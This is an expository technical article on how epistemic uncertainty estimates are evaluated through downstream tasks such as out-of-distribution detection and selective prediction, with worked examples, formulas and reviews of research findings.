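# Downstream tasks as tests of epistemic uncertainty estimates

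## Epistemic uncertainty and why it has no direct check

A machine-learning model that predicts an outcome from an input, such as a diagnosis from a scan, usually outputs a probability for each possible outcome. A probability near one half can arise for two reasons. The outcome may be partly random, so that even a perfect model could not predict it with certainty, or the model may have been trained on too little relevant data. Researchers call uncertainty due to randomness in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty due to limited knowledge epistemic. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the model's overall prediction and includes both.

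Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili and guesses whether "kichwa" means head or tail faces the same even odds as someone calling a coin toss. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but there is no comparable source for the coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more information can remove, though what counts as removable depends on the setting. In another of their examples, two classes overlap when a single feature describes each input but separate completely when a second feature is added. More one-feature data would not have removed the overlap. "Irreducible" in this literature therefore means irreducible by more data of the same kind. Some critics would rather start from the decision at hand than from the distinction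 between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Splitting total uncertainty in two

In classification the usual yardstick is Shannon entropy. For a distribution $p$ that gives each outcome $y$ the probability $p(y)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

It is 0 when one outcome has probability 1, and 1 bit for a fair coin.

A single prediction of 0.5 is compatible with either source of uncertainty, so the split needs several predictions for the same input, each from a model that fits the training data. Write $M$ for the number of models, $p_m$ for the distribution that model $m$ outputs at the input, and $\bar p$ for the average of those distributions. Then

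$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The middle term estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its output is due to chance under that model, and the middle term averages this entropy over the models. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is the number of bits that learning the true outcome would reveal about which model is right. It is 0 when all the models' predictions agree and grows as they diverge.

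Several methods can produce the predictions. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it and draw several sets of weights from the approximation. Each set gives one prediction.

Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation. Dropout switches off random units during training, originally to prevent overfitting. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on at prediction time. They ran the same network many times on one input, with different units off in each run, then averaged the outputs and used their spread as a measure of model uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian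 process, a well-studied probabilistic model. The method is popular largely because it needs no change to a network that already uses dropout.

Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty without Bayesian methods. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, separately on the full training set and averaged their predicted probabilities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Training each network on its own resampled dataset, the classical method for ensembles, made performance worse.

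### Two inputs with the same odds

Suppose two models classify inputs as positive or negative. For input A, both output a probability of 0.5 for the positive class. For input B, one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
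| Input B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | about 0.08 bits | about 0.92 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same for both inputs, so total uncertainty is 1 bit for both. At A, each model has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic term is zero. At B, each model is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the outcome at A is a coin toss, while the outcome at B is almost settled but the training data are not yet enough to identify it, so more data should help only at B.

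The size of an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty estimate may be misleading, because it depends on how the models were produced. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training doesn't change the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain, so the variance across an ensemble is proportional to $\alpha^2$, the variance of the random starting weights. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same formula with $\tau^2$, the variance of the prior, in place of $\alpha^2$. The ensemble is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the reported uncertainty even though the data are the same. This factor is the same at every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs in the same order as exact inference. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024)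 reports a related effect. When each "model" is itself the average of a sub-ensemble, measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the sub-ensembles grow, for instance as random forests gain trees.

### What a test set leaves open

An ordinary test set records only one label per input, which is too little to check epistemic uncertainty estimates.

If the models are right about both A and B, roughly five hundred of every thousand inputs like A will turn out positive, and so will roughly five hundred of every thousand like B. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of predicting from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. A prediction of 50% may cover scans that are all truly ambiguous, or an even mix of clear yes and clear no cases that the model cannot tell apart. With one label per scan, the two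 situations produce identical data. Calibration, the standard check that events with a predicted probability of 50% happen half the time, is perfect in both cases because it measures only total uncertainty.

A second, independent label for each input would distinguish inputs like A from inputs like B. Two readers would disagree on half of the inputs like A, but on only about 2% of the inputs like B if one of the two models is right each time. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) similarly proves that a model trained on pairs of labels can separate the two parts of its uncertainty, while a model trained on one label per input can estimate only the total, unless someone adds assumptions about how the data arise. However, second labels are often unavailable. Several doctors can read the same scan, but Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once.

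Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter form of calibration that works with one label per input. It groups inputs by the whole spread of their predictions instead of only their average, and requires the share of positives in each group to match the group's average prediction. If 80% of inputs like B were positive, the predictor would fail, even if an opposite error among inputs like A hid the problem from ordinary calibration. But Hoarau also proves that for any predictor that passes, the spread adds no information about the label once the average is known. A program that attached spreads at random to well-calibrated averages would also pass. So the test can reject an estimate, but passing it is weak evidence that 0.92 bits is the right figure for B.

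Epistemic uncertainty is hard to check partly because outcome probabilities are unknown. It also depends on what the model could have learned from its training data, and test labels provide little evidence of that. The figure for B is right only if the training data leave both answers about as open as the two models' predictions imply. The data may instead favour one answer, which one of the networks missed through an accident of training. Checking this would require the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network. The zero for A could also be wrong, because two models that share a wrong assumption will agree with each other even when much remains to learn.

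Training a model to report its own epistemic uncertainty, with a loss meant to favour accurate reports, does not avoid the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) shows why, and the A/B example illustrates the main difficulty. Let $L(Q, y)$ be the loss for reporting the spread $Q$ when the label turns out to be $y$. The evidence justifies different reports for A and B, but the label is positive with probability 0.5 in both cases. Any report therefore has the same expected loss for both, $\tfrac12 L(Q,0) + \tfrac12 L(Q,1)$, and whichever report minimises it for A also minimises it for B. Bengs and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, a false report sometimes has a lower expected loss than the accurate one. These conditions cover the types of loss in common use, though not every conceivable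 loss. Labels are sampled from a true distribution over outcomes, but Bengs and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for a distribution over probabilities.

If we knew the true outcome probabilities, we could at least compute the regret, which is the model's expected error at an input minus the lowest expected error any predictor could achieve there. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this is impossible with only one label per input, which is why researchers use surrogate tasks instead.

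### Validation by use

Indirect tests of uncertainty estimates are as old as the popular methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted in 2016 that "ground truth" uncertainty is usually unavailable, so they checked calibration and whether uncertainty rose on images of unfamiliar classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for testing estimates on downstream tasks in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. In *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should specify what an uncertainty score ought to be good for, since uncertainty has no agreed formal definition. They list five uses: deferring hard cases to an expert, detecting errors, detecting inputs from another distribution, detecting that a whole dataset has shifted, and predicting how far accuracy will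 drop.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty exists to inform a decision.
2. A better estimate gives better decisions.
3. When a method gives better decisions, nothing other than a better estimate explains them.
4. Thus a method that gives better decisions estimates epistemic uncertainty better.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to inform decisions. Gal and Ghahramani motivate their method with the example of a post office that passes unclear zip codes to a human sorter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of a system's uncertainty may make no difference when the system must commit to an answer at once. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty starts to matter when the system can decline to answer or someone can collect more data.

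Better estimates lead to better decisions only up to a point, because many downstream tasks just rank inputs by their estimates, then abstain on the highest or label them first. A method whose estimates were all one tenth of another's, reporting 0.092 bits instead of 0.92, would perform equally well. Even a perfect result on such a task therefore confirms the order of the estimates but does not test their size.

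The argument is an inference from effect to cause, so it depends mostly on the claim that nothing else explains the better decisions. Two rival explanations are possible.

A downstream task may reward a quantity other than epistemic uncertainty. When the task is abstaining to avoid errors, for example, a score gains nothing by putting B far above A, because the averaged prediction is equally likely to be wrong at both. A benchmark by Bouvier and colleagues on seven tabular datasets is consistent with this. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. For a deep ensemble of ten networks, total uncertainty detected errors with an AUROC of 0.798, and epistemic uncertainty with 0.748. Epistemic uncertainty did better at detecting inputs from another distribution, with 0.579 against 0.506 for total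 uncertainty. A plain measure of distance to the nearest training examples, which uses no predictive model, reached 0.639. The shifts were mild, such as splits by gender or occupation, and all the scores for detecting them are low. Still, anyone who used each task to judge the epistemic estimate would reach opposite conclusions.

The other possible explanation is that the method simply predicts better. This is especially plausible for ensembles, because their disagreement and their improved accuracy are mathematically linked. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, and points out that averaging improves on the members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions. At input B, the two models have an average Brier score of 0.98 and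 their averaged prediction scores 0.5, a gain of 0.48. At A, the gain is zero. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves the score, whether or not it also measures ignorance.

Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement adds anything beyond the uncertainty of the individual networks. They trained ten ensembles on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared familiar test images with shifted ones. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images, as earlier work had found. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or lost statistical significance. They also matched an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of nearly the same Brier score. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the wider network's gains can't come from disagreement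 because it has no members to disagree. This is strong evidence against crediting an ensemble's success to its epistemic estimate by default, though it covers only image classification and fairly moderate shifts.

Experimenters can control for differences in predictive accuracy. Wang and colleagues compute all the scores they compare from the same set of predictions, so accuracy cannot differ between them. Paplhám and colleagues let the predictors differ but rescale each result so that 0 is the best possible ordering of that predictor's inputs and 1 is a random ordering. Neither method helps when success at the task depends on a quantity other than epistemic uncertainty, because a score can then order the inputs perfectly for the task and still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly.

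## What separating two datasets shows

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling inputs from the training distribution apart from inputs from another distribution. It is a convenient test of epistemic uncertainty estimates because the experimenter only has to know which dataset each input came from. The test does not require true outcome probabilities or second labels.

### The usual test

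Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the test that later benchmarks follow. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term as well. The test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks.
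2. Collect two sets of test images: unseen images from the same dataset, and images from a different one, such as the photographs of house numbers in SVHN.
3. Compute the uncertainty score for every image in both sets.
4. Measure how reliably the score ranks the outside images above the familiar ones, and report the result as AUROC.

For a score $s$, a random familiar image $x$ and a random outside image $x'$,

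$$\text{AUROC}(s) = \Pr\big(s(x') > s(x)\big) + \tfrac12 \Pr\big(s(x') = s(x)\big).$$

The second term counts ties as half. The whole expression equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of outside images that a detector flags (the true-positive rate) against the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate) as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

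AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in its chosen digit was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually more confident about real digits than about noise.

The argument for using this test on epistemic estimates is that they should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. Models that fit the same training data should agree on inputs like those in the data but disagree on others, because the data do not determine the answer there.

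How well the two datasets can be separated depends heavily on how unfamiliar the outside inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech. Its confidence separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for words in blogs, which are closer to newspaper style. Benchmarks now group outside datasets into "near" and "far". *OpenOOD* (2022) describes near datasets as differing only in what the images show, and far ones as also differing obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, whose images show single objects, the later version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts two datasets of other kinds of objects as near, and datasets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far.

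The grouping is less principled for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort outside datasets by meaning. They instead sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so a near dataset for ImageNet is one on which those detectors performed poorly.

### The best possible score

Write $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ for the probability density of familiar inputs at $x$, and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ for the density of outside inputs. Flagging the inputs around $x$ adds false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and correct detections in proportion to $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. A detector with a limited budget of false alarms should therefore spend it where each one buys the most detections, which is where the ratio

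$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

is highest.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, makes this exact. Let $C^*(x)$ be 1 where the ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere. Let $C$ be any other detector whose false-positive rate is no higher. At every $x$,

$$\big(C^*(x) - C(x)\big)\big(p_{\text{ood}}(x) - \tau\, p_{\text{id}}(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

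Where the second factor is positive, $C^*$ is 1 and $C$ cannot exceed it. Where the second factor is negative, $C^*$ is 0 and $C$ cannot be lower. Summing over all inputs gives

$$\text{TPR}(C^*) - \text{TPR}(C) \ge \tau\,\big(\text{FPR}(C^*) - \text{FPR}(C)\big),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If $C$ uses the same budget of false alarms as $C^*$, the right-hand side is zero, so $C$ cannot catch more outside inputs. This holds for every budget, so no score has a higher AUROC than the density ratio. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use the lemma to defend the ratio as the principled score for detection. Paplhám and colleagues draw the consequence for epistemic uncertainty: the ratio involves only the densities of the inputs, and neither the labels nor the model's errors appear in it.

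A thought experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) shows how much separating two datasets can differ from estimating epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone relabels a dataset of handwritten digits by whether the hundredth pixel is black. The images have not changed, so the density ratio between them and, say, photographs of shoes stays the same. But a classifier can now get every label right by checking one pixel, and the same rule works on shoes. An accurate estimate of its epistemic uncertainty would be near zero on both datasets, so it would fail to separate them.

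Conversely, a program can pass the test perfectly without estimating epistemic uncertainty. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an optimal classifier trained only to tell the two datasets apart ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does. This classifier is trained without class labels, so it can't estimate uncertainty about them. In the tabular benchmark by Bouvier and colleagues, distance to the training examples detected shifts better than an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. The density ratio may explain this result too, because distance roughly indicates where $p_{\text{id}}$ is low.

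Even perfect knowledge of the familiar data is not enough, because the ratio also depends on the outside data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single number as input. Familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and outside inputs with mean 2, both with variance 1. A score that ranks inputs by how improbable they are under the correct model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it wrongly flags familiar inputs far below zero, where outside inputs are even rarer. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far below zero gives an AUROC approaching 0.92, the best possible, because it ranks inputs from low to high.

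Zhang and Wischik consider outside inputs that cluster tightly around 0 instead. The correct model assigns them a higher probability than most familiar inputs, and the AUROC of the same score drops to nearly 0. *GradPCA* (2025) states more generally that any fixed detector does no better than guessing on some outside distribution. An AUROC therefore depends on the particular pair of datasets as well as the score.

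### Outliers and errors

A score that separates datasets well may serve a user poorly if the goal is to avoid wrong predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 familiar images and 20 on 100 shifted images that show the same classes, such as scans from another hospital. The user rejects the half of the images with the highest scores and relies on the predictions for the rest.

| Score | AUROC for detecting shifted images | Errors among the 100 images kept |
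|---|---|---|
| Ranks every shifted image above every familiar one | 1.0 | 10 |
| The same, but with the 10 familiar errors moved to the top | 0.90 | 2 on average |
| Flags exactly the 30 errors and ties all other images | 0.55 | 0 |

The perfect detector rejects all the shifted images, including the 80 that the classifier got right, and keeps all 10 errors on familiar images. The overall error rate falls only from 15% to 10%. Moving the familiar errors to the top of the ranking helps the user, but it places 10 of the 100 familiar images above every shifted one, which lowers the AUROC to 0.90.

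The score that flags exactly the errors is ideal for avoiding them, but its AUROC for separating shifted images from familiar ones is 0.55, barely better than chance. It flags 20% of the shifted images and 10% of the familiar ones, so a shifted image scores higher than a familiar one in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. Another 74% of pairs are ties and count half, which gives 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call the two targets the outlier label, which records where an input came from, and the failure label, which records whether the classifier got it wrong. They object that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but measure success with the outlier label. In one of their examples, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears is given an ape of a breed missing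 from its training data. People can disagree about whether this ape is an outlier, but the failure label depends only on whether the classifier called it a bear.

Researchers differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested distorted copies of familiar inputs as one source of OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" version of their test, in which a blurred photograph of a dog counts as familiar because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Flagging the same image as OOD can therefore be correct in one test and a false alarm in another. Jaeger and colleagues find the label "near" misleading because blurred images and new breeds are even nearer to the familiar data, and OOD benchmarks had mostly left them out.

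Training a network to detect new classes can even reduce its accuracy on familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and a second to also be uncertain about a large collection of outside images. The second network was better at detecting most datasets of new classes, but its accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes was over 10% lower. It would therefore score higher on most tests of outlier detection, even though it misclassifies more of the shifted images.

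### Features a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that a classifier trained only on familiar classes may lack the information to detect inputs from other classes. Training encourages it to learn only features that tell the familiar classes apart. A cat–dog classifier may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane shares the features that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

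To demonstrate the problem, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the image's features (the numbers in the network's last hidden layer) lie from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. This score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features almost entirely overlapped.

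Three classes are an easy case, so they also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet and estimated the best that any score could do. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to tell familiar images from outside ones using labelled features of both, an advantage no ordinary detection method has. They treated the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no score computed from those features can remove. This is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, on outside images from classes absent from ImageNet, the gap was over 5 percentage points even for the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle.

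Scores based on the uncertainty of the prediction can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and the reverse. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a classifier's prediction should be uncertain. Common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as on familiar images.

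Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods do not solve this problem, because epistemic uncertainty still concerns which label is right, not where the input came from. These methods should give a photograph with two right answers high aleatoric but low epistemic uncertainty. But as familiar data accumulate, the models that fit them become more alike, and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, training on enough photographs of cats and dogs would make airplanes familiar. The density ratio, however, does not shrink as the training set grows.

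They checked this with an approximate Bayesian treatment of a network's last layer, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to that of a single network with no epistemic estimate.

The argument shows that the two quantities differ in principle, but the experiment may exaggerate how quickly detection worsens in practice. Enough data can determine the weights of a single linear layer. In a large network, many different weights may fit the familiar data equally well but disagree about airplanes, no matter how many cats and dogs the training set contains. Their disagreement could then remain useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

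### High scores from evidential networks

Evidential deep learning provides a direct test of whether success at detection implies a sound epistemic estimate. An evidential network needs no ensemble, because its single prediction for each input is a distribution over possible class probabilities. For $K$ classes, the network typically outputs $K$ positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by their sum. The larger the sum, the narrower the distribution and the lower the reported epistemic uncertainty. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), many authors claim that these methods are state of the art at tasks such as OOD detection.

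Shen, Ryu and colleagues examined what the networks learn in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They proved that several widely used training objectives have the same ideal output for familiar inputs. In the most common version it is

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k \mid x),$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is a setting that the researcher chooses before training. The total is therefore $K + 1/\lambda$. With ten classes it is 110 if $\lambda$ is 0.01, and 10,010 if $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so the reported uncertainty cannot represent what more data would remove. Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed: as the training set grew, the networks became more accurate, but their mutual information stayed almost constant.

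Some of these networks still detected outside images very well. One method, belief matching, separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.975 and averaged 0.943 over four outside datasets. Shen and colleagues compared it with their own method, which trains 100 networks on random subsets of the data and then trains a single network to reproduce their disagreement. The epistemic uncertainty from their method fell as data accumulated, as it should, and its average AUROC was 0.949. The two methods therefore scored almost the same on the CIFAR-10 detection test, even though only one produced estimates that respond to the amount of data.

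Evidential methods did worse in other settings. When CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was the familiar dataset, belief matching averaged only 0.71, while a network trained to reproduce an ensemble's disagreement averaged 0.76. Another evidential method was far below chance on CIFAR-10 when scored by mutual information. So the test gives some poor estimates low scores, but an estimate can score highly and still be poor.

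Shen and colleagues explain the successes by comparing evidential networks with energy-based detectors, an existing type of OOD detector. Energy-based detectors use the total size of a classifier's outputs as their score and train it to be large on familiar inputs. Evidential networks treat the total of the $\alpha_k$ in almost exactly the same way. Two experiments support the comparison. Detection stayed about as good when a simple squared error with much the same target replaced the probabilistic training objective. Smaller values of $\lambda$ also generally improved detection, even though $\lambda$ is an arbitrary setting unrelated to how much the data reveal. Shen and colleagues still consider evidential networks usable as efficient detectors, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of missing knowledge.

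### When detection is the goal

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful in itself because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a classifier in open use will receive inputs that belong to none of its classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier given an image of an apple can only be wrong, and it may be confidently wrong.

If the 100 outside images in the earlier example all belonged to unknown classes, the classifier would get every one of them wrong and make 110 errors on the 200 images. A perfect detector that rejected the outside images would cut the error rate from 55% to 10%. The score that flags exactly the errors would now have an AUROC of 0.95, because the outlier label and the failure label disagree only about the 10 familiar errors. The objection that the test measures the wrong target is therefore much weaker for this kind of shift.

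The test is no better as evidence about epistemic uncertainty, though, if that means regret. A predictor that must answer "cat" or "dog" is wrong about every airplane, so even the best such predictor does no better than the model. The model's regret is therefore zero on airplanes, which a detector should flag.

Detection can also be combined with the classifier's own errors, and Paplhám and colleagues note that the best score then changes. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from outside. An error on a familiar input costs 1, accepting an outside input costs $c$, and rejecting any input costs $\delta$, which is less than $c$. Let $r(x)$ be the classifier's expected error at $x$ if the input is familiar. Comparing the average cost of accepting $x$ with the cost of rejecting it gives the rule to reject when

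$$r(x) + \frac{\pi\,(c-\delta)}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)} > \delta.$$

If outside inputs never occur, only the expected error $r(x)$ matters. The more common or harmful they are, the more weight the density ratio gets. An epistemic estimate might help approximate either term, but $r(x)$ includes errors due to chance, and the ratio doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

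Jaeger and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require either density. It ranks inputs by the score, rejects the most uncertain ones, and measures the classifier's error rate on the rest, averaged over all rejection thresholds. They apply it to familiar images, distorted images, and images from new classes. When testing on new classes, they exclude familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging those images doesn't affect a detector's result.

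## Selective prediction and how it is scored

The test that Jaeger and colleagues propose comes from selective prediction, the study of models that may abstain. As early as 1957, Chi-Keung Chow analysed when a character-recognition system should decline to name a character, and he developed the analysis further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed amount $\delta$. Let $r(x)$ again be the predictor's expected error at $x$, which here is the probability that its answer is wrong. A policy sets $a(x)$ to 1 where the model answers and to 0 where it abstains. Its average cost is

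$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,r(x) + (1-a(x))\,\delta\big] = \delta + \mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,(r(x)-\delta)\big].$$

The first $\delta$ on the right is the same for every policy, so the best policy minimizes the second term. It does this by answering wherever $r(x)-\delta$ is negative and abstaining wherever it is positive, which is where the expected error exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

When a model answers with the most probable class, its expected error is 1 minus that class's probability. With two classes, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, it should answer "positive" when the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answer "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the range matters, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.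 If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than answering, because the more probable of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

The derivation also works for other losses. In regression, $r(x)$ can be the expected squared error. The penalty for abstaining may also differ between inputs, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), in which case $\delta(x)$ replaces $\delta$.

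Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose the threshold on expected error drops slightly below 0.30 and the model rejects another 1% of inputs. Each of those inputs had an expected error of about 0.30, so rejecting them removes errors equal to about 0.3% of all inputs. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at every threshold without labels.

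All of this assumes the true probabilities are known, but real systems have only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which could help if a model is more overconfident about some classes than others.

### Coverage and selective risk

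Chow's rule also needs a known cost of abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that anyone could set sensible costs for, say, an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead use two quantities that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) define in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is its average error on those inputs:

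$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[a(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a(x)\,r(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[a(x)]}.$$

A user can then set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model. The ideal score is the same in both. A user who knew $r(x)$ would accept inputs in order of expected error, lowest first, until the selective risk reached the limit.

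El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a setting in which all uncertainty is epistemic, because the labels contain no randomness and some classifier in a given family is always right. Their rule is to abstain wherever the classifiers in the family that fit all the training data disagree. This rule never makes an error, because the perfect classifier is one of those that must agree. If the family is finite, the upper bound on the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. No other rule that guarantees zero errors has higher coverage. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, some input distributions force any zero-error rule to abstain on every input.

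This rule is a yes-or-no version of ensemble disagreement, so disagreement alone is the right reason to abstain in at least one setting. The guarantee fails when labels are random, because classifiers can then agree on an answer that turns out wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied coverage and selective risk to trained deep networks. They compared two confidence scores, the highest predicted probability and the negative variance under Monte Carlo dropout. The scores performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the highest probability and more than 20% with dropout.

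They also gave a procedure for choosing a threshold that guarantees a desired risk:

1. Sort a set of labelled examples by confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the accepted examples.
3. Use the binomial distribution to find the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If this bound is below the desired risk, accept more examples. Otherwise accept fewer, and repeat.

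Each trial could give a misleading result by chance, so the procedure divides the permitted probability of failure among them. On CIFAR-10, with a desired risk of 2%, the resulting threshold accepted 84.7% of the test images. The network misclassified 1.5% of those, compared with about 6.5% of all test images when it did not abstain.

### A curve from ten predictions

Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, two of them wrong, and ranks them by confidence, with rank 1 the most confident. The table compares two possible rankings, one with the errors at ranks 1 and 10 and the other with the errors at ranks 5 and 6.

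| Coverage | Selective risk, errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Selective risk, errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.303 | 0.149 |

At 70% coverage, for example, the model answers the seven inputs it is most confident about. One of those answers is wrong under the first ranking and two are wrong under the second, so the selective risks are 1/7 and 2/7.

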